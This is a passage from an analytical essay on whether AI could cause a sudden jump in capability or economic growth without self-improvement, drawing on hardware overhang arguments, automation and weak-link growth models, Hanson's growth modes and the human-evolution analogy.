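AI Impacts writes that the argument from rapid copying "seems to us to rest on a confusion". Almost every product takes a lot of effort to develop and much less to reproduce, and software is especially easy to copy. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers, but each copy replaces one that was only slightly worse. If easy copying caused jumps, jumps would be very common.

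The same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose a data center replaces a million copies of one system with a million copies of another that does 10% more work on the same hardware. Its total output rises by 10%, just as it would if it ran one copy instead of a million.

In another version of the overhang argument, finding the right software takes far more computation than training it, and training takes far more than running it. Researchers who found the software would then have plenty of hardware to train and run it. AI Impacts gives the same reply, but admits that it may not have understood a stronger form of the argument.

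MTAIR reaches a similar conclusion about spare hardware. If AI approaches the level of HLMI slowly, developers can gradually use more of the available hardware. An overhang therefore isn't enough to cause a jump, but it can greatly enlarge one that has another cause, such as the discovery of a missing component.

AI Impacts agrees that human-level software produced today would be much better than what existing computers run and might spread quickly to many of them. That would be a jump, but the software would already have been a jump by other measures. This explains where the jump came from, but gives less reassurance that its effect would be small.

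The replies are weakest when the new software is of a different kind, such as the brain-like AI that Byrnes expects. Hardly anyone would be running an earlier version, so its copies would replace language models. If it did ten times as much useful work as a language model on the same chips, switching all the chips to it would multiply their output by ten. People would only have to copy the software and move customers over. Without a large stock of suitable chips, it could spread only as fast as factories made new ones.

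Language models would not necessarily have used up the overhang either. Even if they kept every chip busy, a new system that needed a thousandth as much hardware per copy could run a thousand copies on the chips that had run one language model. AI Impacts would still be right that software caused the jump, but the existing chips would have allowed it to change the world's total capability instead of remaining a laboratory result. The effect would be smaller if the new system ran poorly on chips bought for language models, and more gradual if early versions were inefficient.

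Reasoning models are a milder example of a software change that let developers use existing hardware differently. On Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps when it had to answer immediately, while its reasoning version, R1, could do more than 100. The gain came partly from letting the model compute more before each answer, which required no new kind of chip. Because the task is narrow, this large gain is not evidence that general ability jumped by as much.

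The shift to reasoning models also disrupted forecasts. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested a way of estimating a model's capability by having other models compare records of its work. When the judges predated reasoning models, their estimates of the new models' capability were too low. A forecasting method that works well for one kind of model may therefore give too little warning of what the next kind can do.

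## Could the economy jump when the technology does not?

Even if AI improves steadily, its effect on the economy could be sudden. Few employers want a machine that costs slightly more than the worker it would replace, but they may want millions once it costs slightly less. In some economic models, steady progress leads to extremely fast growth even though AI does no research. Economists disagree mainly about how much the tasks machines still can't do would hold back the rest of the economy.

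### Payoff thresholds

A technology's value can jump even when the technology improves gradually, because some uses become possible only past a threshold. AI Impacts gives the example of boats. Their range may improve by a few miles a year, but nobody can settle the next island until a boat can reach it.

AI Impacts mainly replies that people put more effort into an improvement when they expect it to pay well. Suppose a gun is a hundred times more useful if its bullets travel just over 500 meters a second than just under, and today's guns fire at 100 meters a second. Manufacturers would accept nearly a hundred times the usual cost to make the faster gun, so it would appear early, at a price that absorbed most of the benefit. Bullet speed might jump, but the value buyers got for their money would hardly change.

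Buyers would get the rest of the gain as the price fell. If the first fast gun costs a hundred times as much as an ordinary one and its price halves every year, the two will cost the same in between six and seven years. That is rapid progress, but people would have time to see it coming.

AI Impacts admits that this argument is theoretical, with nuclear weapons as its main supporting case. The argument also depends on people foreseeing the payoff and being able to reach it sooner by spending more. If the missing part is an idea that nobody has thought of, more money may not help.

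Investors in AI expect a large payoff. American investment in information-processing equipment was growing at 37.4% a year in the third quarter of 2026, according to *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026). Much of this is spending on AI that has yet to earn its cost back, as we would expect from the gun example. The spending also raises measured output before the new equipment is used, because statisticians count a data center as output when companies build it.

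### Undercutting human workers

Human-level performance may be an unusually important threshold for AI because people do most of the world's work. A machine might be of little use while it is slightly worse than people, then replace them everywhere once it is slightly better. ArnoldIT's *AI, Horses, and Chess Masters* (2026) quotes two examples from Andy Jones. Engines improved for 120 years with little effect on the number of horses in the United States, which then fell by 90% between 1930 and 1950. Chess programs improved by a steady 50 points a year on the Elo rating scale, but grandmasters went from winning 90% of their games against computers in 2000 to losing 90% ten years later.

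The chess figures are slightly inconsistent. By the standard Elo formula, that reversal requires a gain of about 760 points, which takes about 15 years at 50 points a year. Still, 15 years is short compared with the history of computer chess, and chess is a favorable case for a threshold because only winning counts.

Most work is more varied. AI Impacts points out that workers differ in skill, so there is no single human level for a machine to beat, and that machines overtake people at different tasks at different times. A sharp threshold is more likely where an employer has to choose either a person or a machine for a whole job. A driverless truck, for instance, needs a machine that can handle every part of the trip.

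That requirement could produce a jump in particular skills. By the time self-driving cars are safe enough to drive everywhere, they may be far better than people at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could improve suddenly when they spread. AI Impacts replies that one kind of process often replaces another without causing a large jump, and that people can usually use a machine's strengths before it replaces them. Drivers already use computers to navigate, for example. But people can't use every strength this way. If a computer thinks very fast but steers badly, a human driver can't use its speed.

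Replacing workers with machines can also make output grow faster without making it jump. Jones and Tonetti (2026) show in *Past Automation and Future A.I* that if firms automate a task as soon as a machine can do it as cheaply as a worker, the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. If the task costs $100 either way, nobody saves anything on the first day. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps getting cheaper faster than people get better at the task.

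A delay can turn this gradual gain into a sudden one. Suppose the machine's cost falls by 20% a year, but a regulation bars the firm from using it for ten years. When the regulation ends, the machine can do the $100 task for about $11, so the firm immediately saves $89 on the task.

### Hanson's model of machine intelligence

Robin Hanson worked out what such a threshold would do to a whole economy. Hanson (1998), in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, announced the first version, and Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* gives the full model. It starts from a standard equation for output:

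*Y* = *A* × *L*ᵃ × *K*ᵇ × *M*ᶜ

Here *Y* is output, *A* the general level of technology, *L* labor, *M* ordinary computers and *K* all other capital, including education. The exponents determine how much each input affects output. The model is conventional except that Hanson defines labor as the sum of human labor and the labor of machines intelligent enough to substitute for it.

At first, intelligent machines cost too much, so nobody builds any. Ordinary computers make workers more productive, and wages rise with output per person. Computer prices keep falling, and eventually an intelligent machine earns enough to repay its cost. From then on, investors can add to the labor supply by buying machines, and wages fall as fast as computer prices do. People who own a share of the machines could still get richer.

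Let *t* be the growth rate of general technology, *n* that of the human population, and *f* the rate at which computer prices fall. Steady growth is then

(*t* + *an* + *cf*) / (1 − *b* − *c*) before machines substitute for people, and

(*t* + (*a* + *c*)*f*) / (1 − *a* − *b* − *c*) afterwards.

Hanson sets the exponents at *a* = 0.25, *b* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.02. He assumes that general technology improves by 1% a year, population grows by 1.5% a year, and computer prices halve every two years, which makes *f* about 34.7% a year. All rates here are compounded continuously. Growth is 2.07/0.48, or 4.3% a year, before the transition and 10.36/0.23, or 45% a year, after it. At the later rate, output doubles every 18 months.

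Growth rises for two reasons. Labor now depends on machines whose price halves every two years, rather than on a population that grows by 1.5% a year. And because investors can now buy labor, more of each year's extra output can go into increasing production further.

None of this requires machines to improve themselves. They help produce more machines, but technology advances at fixed rates throughout. Hanson also tried adding feedback by letting technology improve with production experience. In that version, lowering labor's exponent from 0.25 to 0.241 and raising that of machines by the same amount cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. In the main model, the same change cuts it only to 14 years.

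Hanson calls the 45% estimate conservative because it leaves out this feedback and assumes diminishing returns. But he also makes the generous assumptions that new machines appear instantly, start work at once and never wear out. The growth estimate also depends heavily on how fast computer prices fall, and would be about 31% if they halved every three years instead of two.

The simple model switches abruptly because machines become competitive at every human job at once. Hanson's second version ranks jobs by how much better people are at them than computers, and computers take over the jobs with the smallest human advantage first. Suppose people's relative advantage is three times as large at the 75th percentile of this ranking as at the 25th. If computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows by 22% a year, machines go from doing 25% of job types to 75% in four years.

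That result partly assumes the fast growth it is meant to explain. To take over those jobs, machines must become about nine times cheaper relative to output per person. They need a factor of three to overcome people's greater advantage, and another factor of three because people crowd into a third as many job types, which holds down their wages. In four years computer prices fall fourfold and output per person rises 2.2-fold, which together make the factor of nine. If output per person grew by only 2% a year, half of all job types would still pass from people to machines in about six years, without any jump in the technology.

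If customers insist on people for some services, growth would still accelerate, but less. If human labor keeps an exponent of 0.05 as a result, the economy doubles every 27 months instead of every 18.

### Why the last tasks matter most

Davidson uses a simpler calculation to show what partial automation does to output. Suppose AI automates half of all tasks. The people who did them move to the other half, so each remaining task gets twice as much human labor. If AI at least keeps pace on its own tasks, total output doubles. In general, automating a share *x* of tasks multiplies output by at least

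1/(1 − *x*).

AI may do much more than keep pace, because developers can run so many copies. The extra work helps less and less, since the human tasks become the bottleneck. On Davidson's best guess about how tight that bottleneck is, unlimited AI labor on the automated tasks would multiply output by at most

1/(1 − *x*)³.

| Share of tasks automated | Minimum gain in output | Maximum gain |
|---|---|---|
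| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.95 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |
| 95% | 20 times | 8,000 times |

The last tasks to be automated matter most because the gains depend on the share of tasks left. Halving that share always doubles the minimum gain. This requires automating half the economy when starting from zero, but only another 2.5 percentage points when starting from 95%.

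Steady automation would therefore produce accelerating growth. If AI automated another 5% of all tasks every year, output would grow under the minimum formula by 5% in the first year, 20% in the year automation went from 70% to 75%, and 100% in the year it went from 90% to 95%. By Christiano's rule this would still be a slow takeoff, because output would double over the four years from 60% to 80% automation before it first doubled in a single year.

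The calculation assumes that people find work on the remaining tasks at once. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has made the same assumption. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, quotes him as saying that if AI automates 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". That would make each worker ten times as productive. Gans replies that clients may not want ten times as much legal work, in which case firms would need fewer lawyers. The rest of the lawyers would have to find different jobs, and Davidson acknowledges leaving out the time this takes.

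Physical capital sets another limit. In Davidson's full model, machinery and equipment do a fixed share of tasks that neither people nor AI can take over. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI doing all cognitive work, without additional capital, would raise output about sixfold, though the full report puts the limit nearer fourfold. The larger numbers in the table are therefore not possible until people or machines have built many more factories, vehicles and power stations.

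An economy short of capital might build it quickly. Suppose the capital stock is worth 2.5 years of output, a fifth of output goes into investment, and 5% of the stock wears out each year, as Jones and Tonetti assume. Capital then grows by 3% a year. If output rose sixfold and the same fraction went into investment, capital would grow by 43% in the first year. That is an upper estimate, because construction takes time and some materials would run short. Still, it suggests that scarce capital would limit the size of the first jump much more than the growth that followed.

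### How strong are the weak links?

The strongest economic case for slow change is that tasks depend on one another. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Jones calls tasks that still need people weak links, and thinks the vast majority of them must be automated before growth can accelerate.

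Jones and Tonetti ask what would happen if machines did some tasks infinitely well while everything else stayed the same. If those tasks account for a share *s* of costs, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one thing makes up for less of another. When σ is zero, tasks are like car bodies and engines, in that extra engines are worthless without bodies to put them in. When σ is one or above, infinite output of any single task gives infinite output overall.

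Software is about 2% of the American economy. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.5, infinitely productive software would make the country only about 2% richer. Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3. At that value, even infinite productivity in a third of the economy, roughly their guess for the share of all cognitive labor, would raise output by less than a fifth. If σ were 0.75, the same change would more than triple output.

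Davidson's formula has the same structure as Jones and Tonetti's calculation but uses different assumptions. Its maximum of 1/(1 − *x*)³ corresponds to an elasticity of two thirds. The bottleneck accounts for two of the three powers, and the third comes from people moving to the tasks that remain. Jones and Tonetti's calculation assumes that people don't change tasks. Keeping Davidson's movement of workers but using an elasticity of 0.3 reduces the maximum gain from 8-fold to 2.7-fold at 50% automation, and from 8,000-fold to 72-fold at 95%. The disagreement is therefore much larger near full automation, though even the lower estimate there allows a very large change.

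Neither value rests on firm evidence. Davidson describes the data behind the estimate as only weakly relevant. Jones and Tonetti's study of the US economy since 1950 supports the general idea of weak links. They calculate that if no more tasks had been automated after 1950, 87% of productivity growth (the growth in output that more labor and capital don't explain) would have disappeared. Improving the machines that already did automated tasks would have contributed little by itself. But they estimated which tasks had been automated by asking ChatGPT, a step they call "heroic". With an elasticity of 0.1 instead of 0.3, the 87% falls to 57%.

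Their forecasts also let machines automate research, so they include the feedback that a takeoff without self-improvement excludes. Even so, if machines across the economy keep improving at their historical pace, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If they improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. The infinite income is a feature of the equations, but it shows how much the forecast depends on whether machines can eventually do every task.

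Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI companies to weak links. Forecasts also depend on the assumed pace of automation. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, partly because automation could come earlier than Jones and Tonetti consider. In Jones and Tonetti's faster scenario, machines improve 9.5 percentage points a year faster than workers do. That would be slow for AI if its recent progress carried over to ordinary jobs, but nobody has established how much of that progress carries over.

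Some weak links may be permanent. Jones and Tonetti give examples of tasks that might always need people, such as comforting a patient with dementia through a confused night, running a kindergarten and playing professional sports. If 5% of tasks always needed people, growth would eventually slow to the rate at which people got better at those tasks, however good machines became at everything else. Output could still become many times larger before then.

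### Linked tasks and slow adoption

Tasks within a single job can also hold each other back. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) model jobs in which the quality of each task multiplies the value of the others, so small flaws compound and one bad result can spoil the whole job. The name refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. A worker who hands some tasks to a machine can concentrate on the rest and do them better, so partial automation may make people more valuable.

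Links between tasks can make adoption sudden even when AI improves smoothly. Automating one task changes the return from automating another, and Gans and Goldfarb find that firms may need to adopt several changes together. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result for work done in sequence, where AI can carry out several neighboring steps in an unbroken chain.

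Suppose each step in a chain of work takes a person 15 minutes, and each handoff to or from an AI takes 10. Automating one step in the middle saves 15 minutes of work but adds 20 minutes of handoffs, so the firm doesn't do it. Automating three neighboring steps saves 45 minutes and still adds only 20. If AI learns those steps one at a time, the firm may automate nothing until AI can do two or three of them, and then automate them all together. Across thousands of firms with different work, these jumps would largely average out unless many firms were waiting for the same ability.

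Firms also have to reorganize. Gans notes that if AI reads medical images, a hospital must decide whether radiologists should both advise other doctors and monitor the AI, or split those duties between specialists. Electricity required a much larger change. The first public power stations opened in the early 1880s, but American factories got most of the productivity gain around the 1920s, after they stopped driving every machine from one central shaft and rearranged their buildings around separate motors. AT&T took nearly a century to fully automate telephone call switching. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) examine this delay as a cautionary tale in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*.

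AI may spread faster because customers can reach it through computers they already own, but adoption was still at an early stage in 2026. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, found that adoption was growing rapidly but most firms used AI lightly or not at all. They judged its effect on total productivity to be small so far and attributed the recent improvement in productivity mostly to causes that predate generative AI. They still thought large and lasting effects were likely. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) takes Jones's argument to mean that those effects are still some way off.

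Official figures are consistent with this. American nonfarm business productivity grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, which is within its ordinary range, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Growth was faster in the information sector, which includes publishing, telecommunications and data centers. Output per worker there grew 13.7% in the year to the second quarter, compared with an average of 7.7% since 2010, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). AI is a possible cause, but the sector employs only 1.8% of workers and produces roughly 7% of output, so six extra points of growth there add about 0.4 points to growth in the whole economy.

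Output per worker across the whole economy grew by 2.17% over the same year, about one percentage point above the average growth rate since 2010. Even if AI caused all of that extra growth, it would have needed to automate only about 1% of tasks during the year, according to Davidson's minimum formula. The formula predicts growth this modest early in a transition, whether the later tasks turn out to be easy or hard to automate.

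## What does human evolution show?

Human evolution may be a case of a small change having enormous effects, of which past technologies offer few examples. Humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor about seven million years ago, and their brains have the same main parts. Yet humans have built nuclear power stations, while chimpanzees make only simple tools. If a modest change to an ape's brain made that difference, a modest change to an AI just below the human level might have a similar effect, even if people did all the research.

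Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008) presents this as a reason to expect a jump that doesn't depend on self-improvement. He thinks the important difference is generality. His example in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) is that bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website for a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, compares the change to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron produces slightly less than one more and runs away if it produces slightly more. The page concludes that AI will "probably" cross a similar threshold.

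In 2008 Yudkowsky called the evidence from human evolution only a light suggestion. Millions of years is long enough for many complex adaptations, so humans may have resulted from a cascade of changes rather than one final part. The final part also can't have been a missing component in the strict sense, because every ancestor had to survive without it. If the important change was in motivation, such as greater curiosity, he would expect AI to become useful earlier than the analogy suggests, without a jump.

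### How much did the brain change?

The earliest members of the human line had brains of around 350 milliliters, and the average for our species peaked at 1,499 milliliters, according to *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (2023). A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and a chimpanzee's about 28 billion. Neuron count alone can't explain human abilities, since an African elephant has about 250 billion neurons.

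A threefold increase is small by the standards of AI. If Anyone Builds It notes that GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and that GPT-4, released four years later, is unofficially estimated to have 1.8 trillion, an increase of more than six triplings. The models improved greatly, but no single tripling took them from the equivalent of an ape to that of a person. Defenders of the analogy therefore have to assume a threshold at one particular size or design, and they acknowledge that nobody knows where it is. AI Impacts adds that if extra hardware brought such disproportionate gains, developers would already be using a lot of it.

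The human brain also differs from an ape's in more than size. *The Energy Dissipation Model of the Evolutionary Imperative* (2026) finds no difference in gross anatomy between human and chimpanzee brains, but notes a few novel features. *Homo floresiensis*, a human relative about a meter tall, had a brain of about 430 cubic centimeters, roughly the size of an ape's. It could still make sophisticated tools, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* (2024). Organization must therefore matter as well as size, which makes it harder to say how small the change was.

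Human brain size increased slowly. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, combined 14 studies covering 233 fossils from the past 3.2 million years. Over the long term, brain size doubled about every 1.7 million years, or grew roughly 0.001% per generation. Most of the growth came in two periods, from 2.0 to 1.5 million years ago and from 0.7 million to 10,000 years ago, with little change in between. *Early Human Speciation, Brain Expansion and Dispersal Influenced by African Climate Pulses* (2013) reports an 80% step increase in brain size when *Homo erectus* appeared about 1.9 million years ago. In Gingerich's data, the growth around that time took half a million years, or about 20,000 generations.

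A larger question is whether natural selection for bigger brains became stronger. *Hard Takeoff* assumes that selection was roughly constant, in which case faster improvement would suggest that intelligence was getting easier to improve. *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 285 skulls, allowing for body size, and found that brains grew gradually within species and faster in later species. This suggests that the strength of selection varied. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* disputes the gradual pattern and finds frequent periods without growth, but this doesn't support constant selection either.

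Selection could have strengthened because intelligence became more valuable. Püschel and colleagues say the acceleration fits a feedback process in which larger brains and culture, technology or language promoted each other. Yudkowsky similarly suspects that better-organized brains made extra size more worthwhile. The fossils record brain size, so they can't show whether brains were becoming easier to improve or better brains were bringing larger benefits.

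Human evolution does not show how fast a comparable change in AI would be. When Yudkowsky and Christiano debated takeoff in 2021, Yudkowsky compared 10,000 years of human progress to a month of AI development, or possibly an hour. Both figures are defensible, because the analogy gives no reason to prefer one evolutionary period over another as the counterpart to the roughly 70 years of AI research. 10,000 years become about five weeks if that period is the seven million years since the split from chimpanzees, and less than two hours if it is the nearly four billion years of life on Earth.

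### What culture contributed

Humans may owe their power more to accumulated knowledge than to individual ability. In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding (2020) attributes the gap between humans and chimpanzees to symbolic language and cumulative culture, and calls it a "zero-to-one difference that cannot be repeated". AI Impacts also doubts that vastly superior individual intelligence explains human success.

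The timing of human progress supports the cultural explanation of human power. Human brains have shrunk slightly over the past 10,000 years, while people have gone from stone tools to spacecraft. Most of the present difference in power between humans and chimpanzees therefore appeared after the human brain stopped growing. Yudkowsky accepts that this later progress needed no new brain design, but points out that a brain selected for chipping hand axes and outwitting other people was also general enough for nuclear engineering. Culture explains how humans used that generality, but chimpanzees could not have used culture in the same way.

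Culture may also have a threshold. Richard Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* cites research suggesting that culture becomes much more useful as people copy each other more accurately. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, a chain of learners lasts ten steps on average, and raising the chance to 95% doubles that to 20.

A simple model shows how this could produce a threshold. Suppose each generation invents new skills equal to 7% of those it inherited. If it passes on 90% of the old ones, the stock of skills shrinks by 3% a generation. If it passes on 95%, the stock grows by 2%. This small improvement in copying turns decline into unlimited growth, although at 25 years a generation the first doubling takes almost 900 years. A reader of Ngo's essay objected that some skills are easier to copy than others, so the number a species can pass on might rise smoothly.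 Ngo agreed this was a good point, but replied that accurate copying matters more when some skills are prerequisites for others.

AI has already passed this threshold. Developers can copy a trained model perfectly, and language models learn from centuries of accumulated writing before anyone uses them. *If Anyone Builds It* concedes that, for this reason, language and science may not act as thresholds for AI. It suggests other thresholds, such as better long-term memory or the ability to keep learning.

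A related argument is that evolution built human learning, which then improved human abilities far faster than evolution could, and that AI training might likewise create something that learns much faster than the training itself. Pope rejects this analogy in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. One difference is that what an animal learned mostly died with it until culture could preserve it, while a model keeps what it learns in training, and developers can build on it.

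### What evolution selected for

Christiano responds to the chimpanzee analogy by arguing that natural selection hardly favored the abilities that now make humans powerful. A chimpanzee gains little from being slightly better at science, and an individual who passes on knowledge may help the group more than its own offspring. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture could therefore have gone unselected for a long time. But AI developers want useful systems and would look for equivalent changes early, so an AI somewhat below human level would be far more useful than a chimpanzee.

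Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, gives an analogy in the comments on Ngo's essay. A physicist who has never studied abstract algebra may learn it very quickly because of years of practice with other mathematics. The physicist's ability in algebra jumps, but only because algebra wasn't the goal before. AI Impacts makes the corresponding point about evolution, that it isn't clear humans were an unusually large improvement on their ancestors at surviving and reproducing in the short term. The group's survey of past technologies fits this, since features that people weren't mainly trying to improve jumped more often than performance did.

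Yudkowsky answers that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the "brain tech" of humans but not 10% of the impact. Since relatively few genetic changes added so many abilities at once, he concludes that some small changes in design bring very large gains in generality. But he accepts that the path to generality should look at least somewhat different when developers aim for it, and that systems such as GPT-3 were already more general but shallower than an animal at a similar stage.

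Yudkowsky's evidence shows that a small change can have a large effect on a brain that selection shaped for other purposes, but not that the best system developers could build just before such a change would be as useless to them as a chimpanzee. That would be true only if generality were of little use until it was nearly complete.

Ngo considers three explanations for why culture didn't evolve earlier and gives each a rough probability. Perhaps culture isn't very useful until a species has enough other skills (40%). Perhaps it would have been useful much earlier, but selection neglected it because language needs both a speaker and a listener (45%). Or perhaps cultural skills are too complex to evolve before other abilities are in place (15%). Only the second explanation supports Christiano, because in the other two cases AI developers might also see little benefit until several abilities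 came together.

Ngo suggests imagining that people bred monkeys for progress toward a technological civilization. Christiano's argument implies that the monkeys' progress would be much steadier than human evolution was, and Shah agrees. Ngo leans slightly toward thinking it would be about as abrupt as ours.

### Could developers overlook something too?

Even if evolution neglected culture, developers might neglect something equally important. Ngo points out that AI researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons*. Developers might also train AI on the tasks that are easiest to measure and hope that the skills carry over to everything else. Ngo calls the resulting mismatch "capabilities misspecification". The longer developers overlook an idea, the larger the eventual jump could be, if the idea becomes more valuable as computing power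 grows, as the Transformer did.

Neural networks are a more convincing example of something researchers overlooked than of a sudden jump. They eventually transformed image recognition, but AI Impacts found no jump in that field equal to ten or more years of progress. Researchers returned to neural networks while the networks were still improving, and much of the later gain depended on faster computers and more data.

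Developers also discover their mistakes much sooner than natural selection could correct its own. A model that scores well on tests but does poor work will disappoint its users within weeks. Shah argues that progress can be smooth even if people aren't cleverer than evolution, as long as they keep judging systems by their usefulness. The risk of a jump is greatest for an ability that users don't reward because it adds little until other abilities are in place. Developers are unlikely to have overlooked long-term memory and continual learning, since their absence is already well known. These abilities could still cause a jump if they proved hard to achieve and then suddenly started working.

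### Differences among humans

A similar argument starts from differences between people. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) summarizes Yudkowsky's view that the gap between an ordinary person and Einstein is trivial compared with the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee, whether measured by number of neurons, brain structure or the amount of evolution required. On this view, people wrongly imagine that the two gaps are about the same size. If AI moves at a steady pace along a scale based on those measures, it will spend a long time below the least capable person, then pass Einstein soon after reaching that person's level.

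Brain volume gives a rough idea of how narrow the human range might be. Gingerich treats one standard deviation as about 10% of volume, so two brains three standard deviations apart differ by about 35%. If an AI's equivalent of brain size doubled every year, it would cross that range in about five months, compared with about 19 months for the threefold gap between chimpanzees and humans.

Brain volume is a poor measure of scientific talent, however. AI Impacts notes that brain size is correlated with intelligence among people, and that more intelligent people seem to be much better at developing new theories in physics, but it considers the size of these relationships an open question. Scientific achievement also exaggerates differences in ability, because success depends on training and opportunity, and whoever makes a discovery first gets most of the credit. The enormous gap between Einstein's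 achievements and a typical physicist's therefore doesn't show how much better a brain has to be to produce work like his.

Human brains can also be similar in design but differ widely in performance. Christiano expected AI to move slowly through the human range on many tasks, as chess programs did over several decades. Because machines are better at some tasks than others, the overall transition would also take longer.

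If the range of human ability is very narrow, AI could cross it at its usual pace, without a jump. People might still have little time between the first AI that could do an average scientist's work and one that surpassed the best scientists.

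## What do the agricultural and industrial revolutions show?

Farming and industry each made the world economy grow far faster, and neither involved intelligent machines, so they are natural precedents for takeoff without self-improvement. But people disagree about whether they were separate jumps in growth or parts of one long acceleration, and most of the data from before the last few centuries are guesses.

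### Growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) divides history into growth modes, long periods in which the economy doubles at a steady pace until a faster process takes over. He fits three modes to estimates of world output over two million years, and adds the growth of animal brains as an earlier comparison. The last column below shows how fast the next economy would double if it outpaced industry by the same factor.

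| Mode | Doubling time | Speedup over the previous mode | Next doubling time at the same speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | – | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 152 times | 15 days |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times | 9 days |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times | 16 days |

Even an economy that doubled every 16 days would be more than seven million times larger after a year.

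The 6.3 years is an estimate from Hanson's fit, not an observed figure. The fit treats the change from farming to industry as so gradual that it was only half complete in 2020. The fitted curve implies that world output should have doubled in about 13 years from 2000, but *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) reports that it took 19. Hanson later estimated that farming sped up growth about 250-fold and industry about 60-fold, according to Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2*. Another speedup in that range would cut a 19-year doubling time to between one and four months.

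The result also depends on how Hanson combines the modes. Adding four exponentials fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%. This version needs an extra mode between farming and industry that doubles every 58 years, which Hanson finds hard to interpret. It also splits the industrial speedup into two smaller steps, so the next doubling time could be anything from about three weeks to four years. Hanson prefers the version with the lower error, but in the abstract of a later revision he wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a mode that doubles in days.

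### A faster rate need not arrive suddenly

Hanson's preferred model estimates separately how fast each mode grows and how abruptly it takes over. It combines an old mode *x* and a new mode *y* as

output = (*x*ᵃ + *y*ᵃ)^(1/*a*).

If *a* is large, the modes substitute for each other and the faster one takes over quickly. If *a* is close to zero, they complement each other and growth speeds up slowly. Hanson estimates that *a* was 2.4 for farming and 0.094 for industry. He suggests that farming competed with hunting for land and labor, while industry and farming complemented each other. Better farming freed workers for industry, and industrial technology improved farms.

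In this formula, the economy's growth rate is a weighted average of the two modes' rates, and the weight on the new mode gradually rises. That weight takes about 6.3/*a* doublings of the new mode to go from 10% to 90%. This is fewer than three doublings for farming, or about 2,400 years, and about 67 for industry, or more than 400 years. The transition to farming therefore took more years but was much more abrupt relative to the new mode's doubling time.

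A new mode that doubled every 2.3 weeks would make the same change in about six weeks if it took over as farming did, and in about three years if it took over as industry did. Even the three-year transition would be fast by Christiano's rule, which counts a takeoff as slow only if output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within one year. If the old economy kept growing at its recent pace, total output would rise by only about 40% in the four years before the first one-year doubling began. In Hanson's illustration of a gradual transition, the new mode first noticeably affects growth in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

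People might be able to see a new growth mode while it was still small. Hanson notes that the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since about 1750, when world output took around a century to double. He wonders whether science was already growing in the faster way that the whole economy later followed. On this view, some activity would already be doubling every few weeks before the next transition showed up in world output. For comparison, the revenue of the leading AI companies was doubling about every six months in late 2025.

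### One accelerating curve

In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer offered a simpler account, in which growth keeps accelerating without any change of mode because more people have more ideas, those ideas improve technology, and better technology supports more people. He tested this on societies that had long been isolated from one another and found that those that started with more people advanced faster.

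The general form of this account is

growth rate = *s* × *y*ᴮ,

where *y* is the size of the population or economy and *s* is a constant. If *B* is zero, growth is exponential. If *B* is above zero, growth speeds up as the economy gets larger, and the curve reaches infinity on a definite date. Kremer's version has *B* equal to one, so the growth rate doubles whenever the population does. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted such a curve to population and jokingly predicted an infinite number of people on Friday, November 13, 2026. Population growth instead peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

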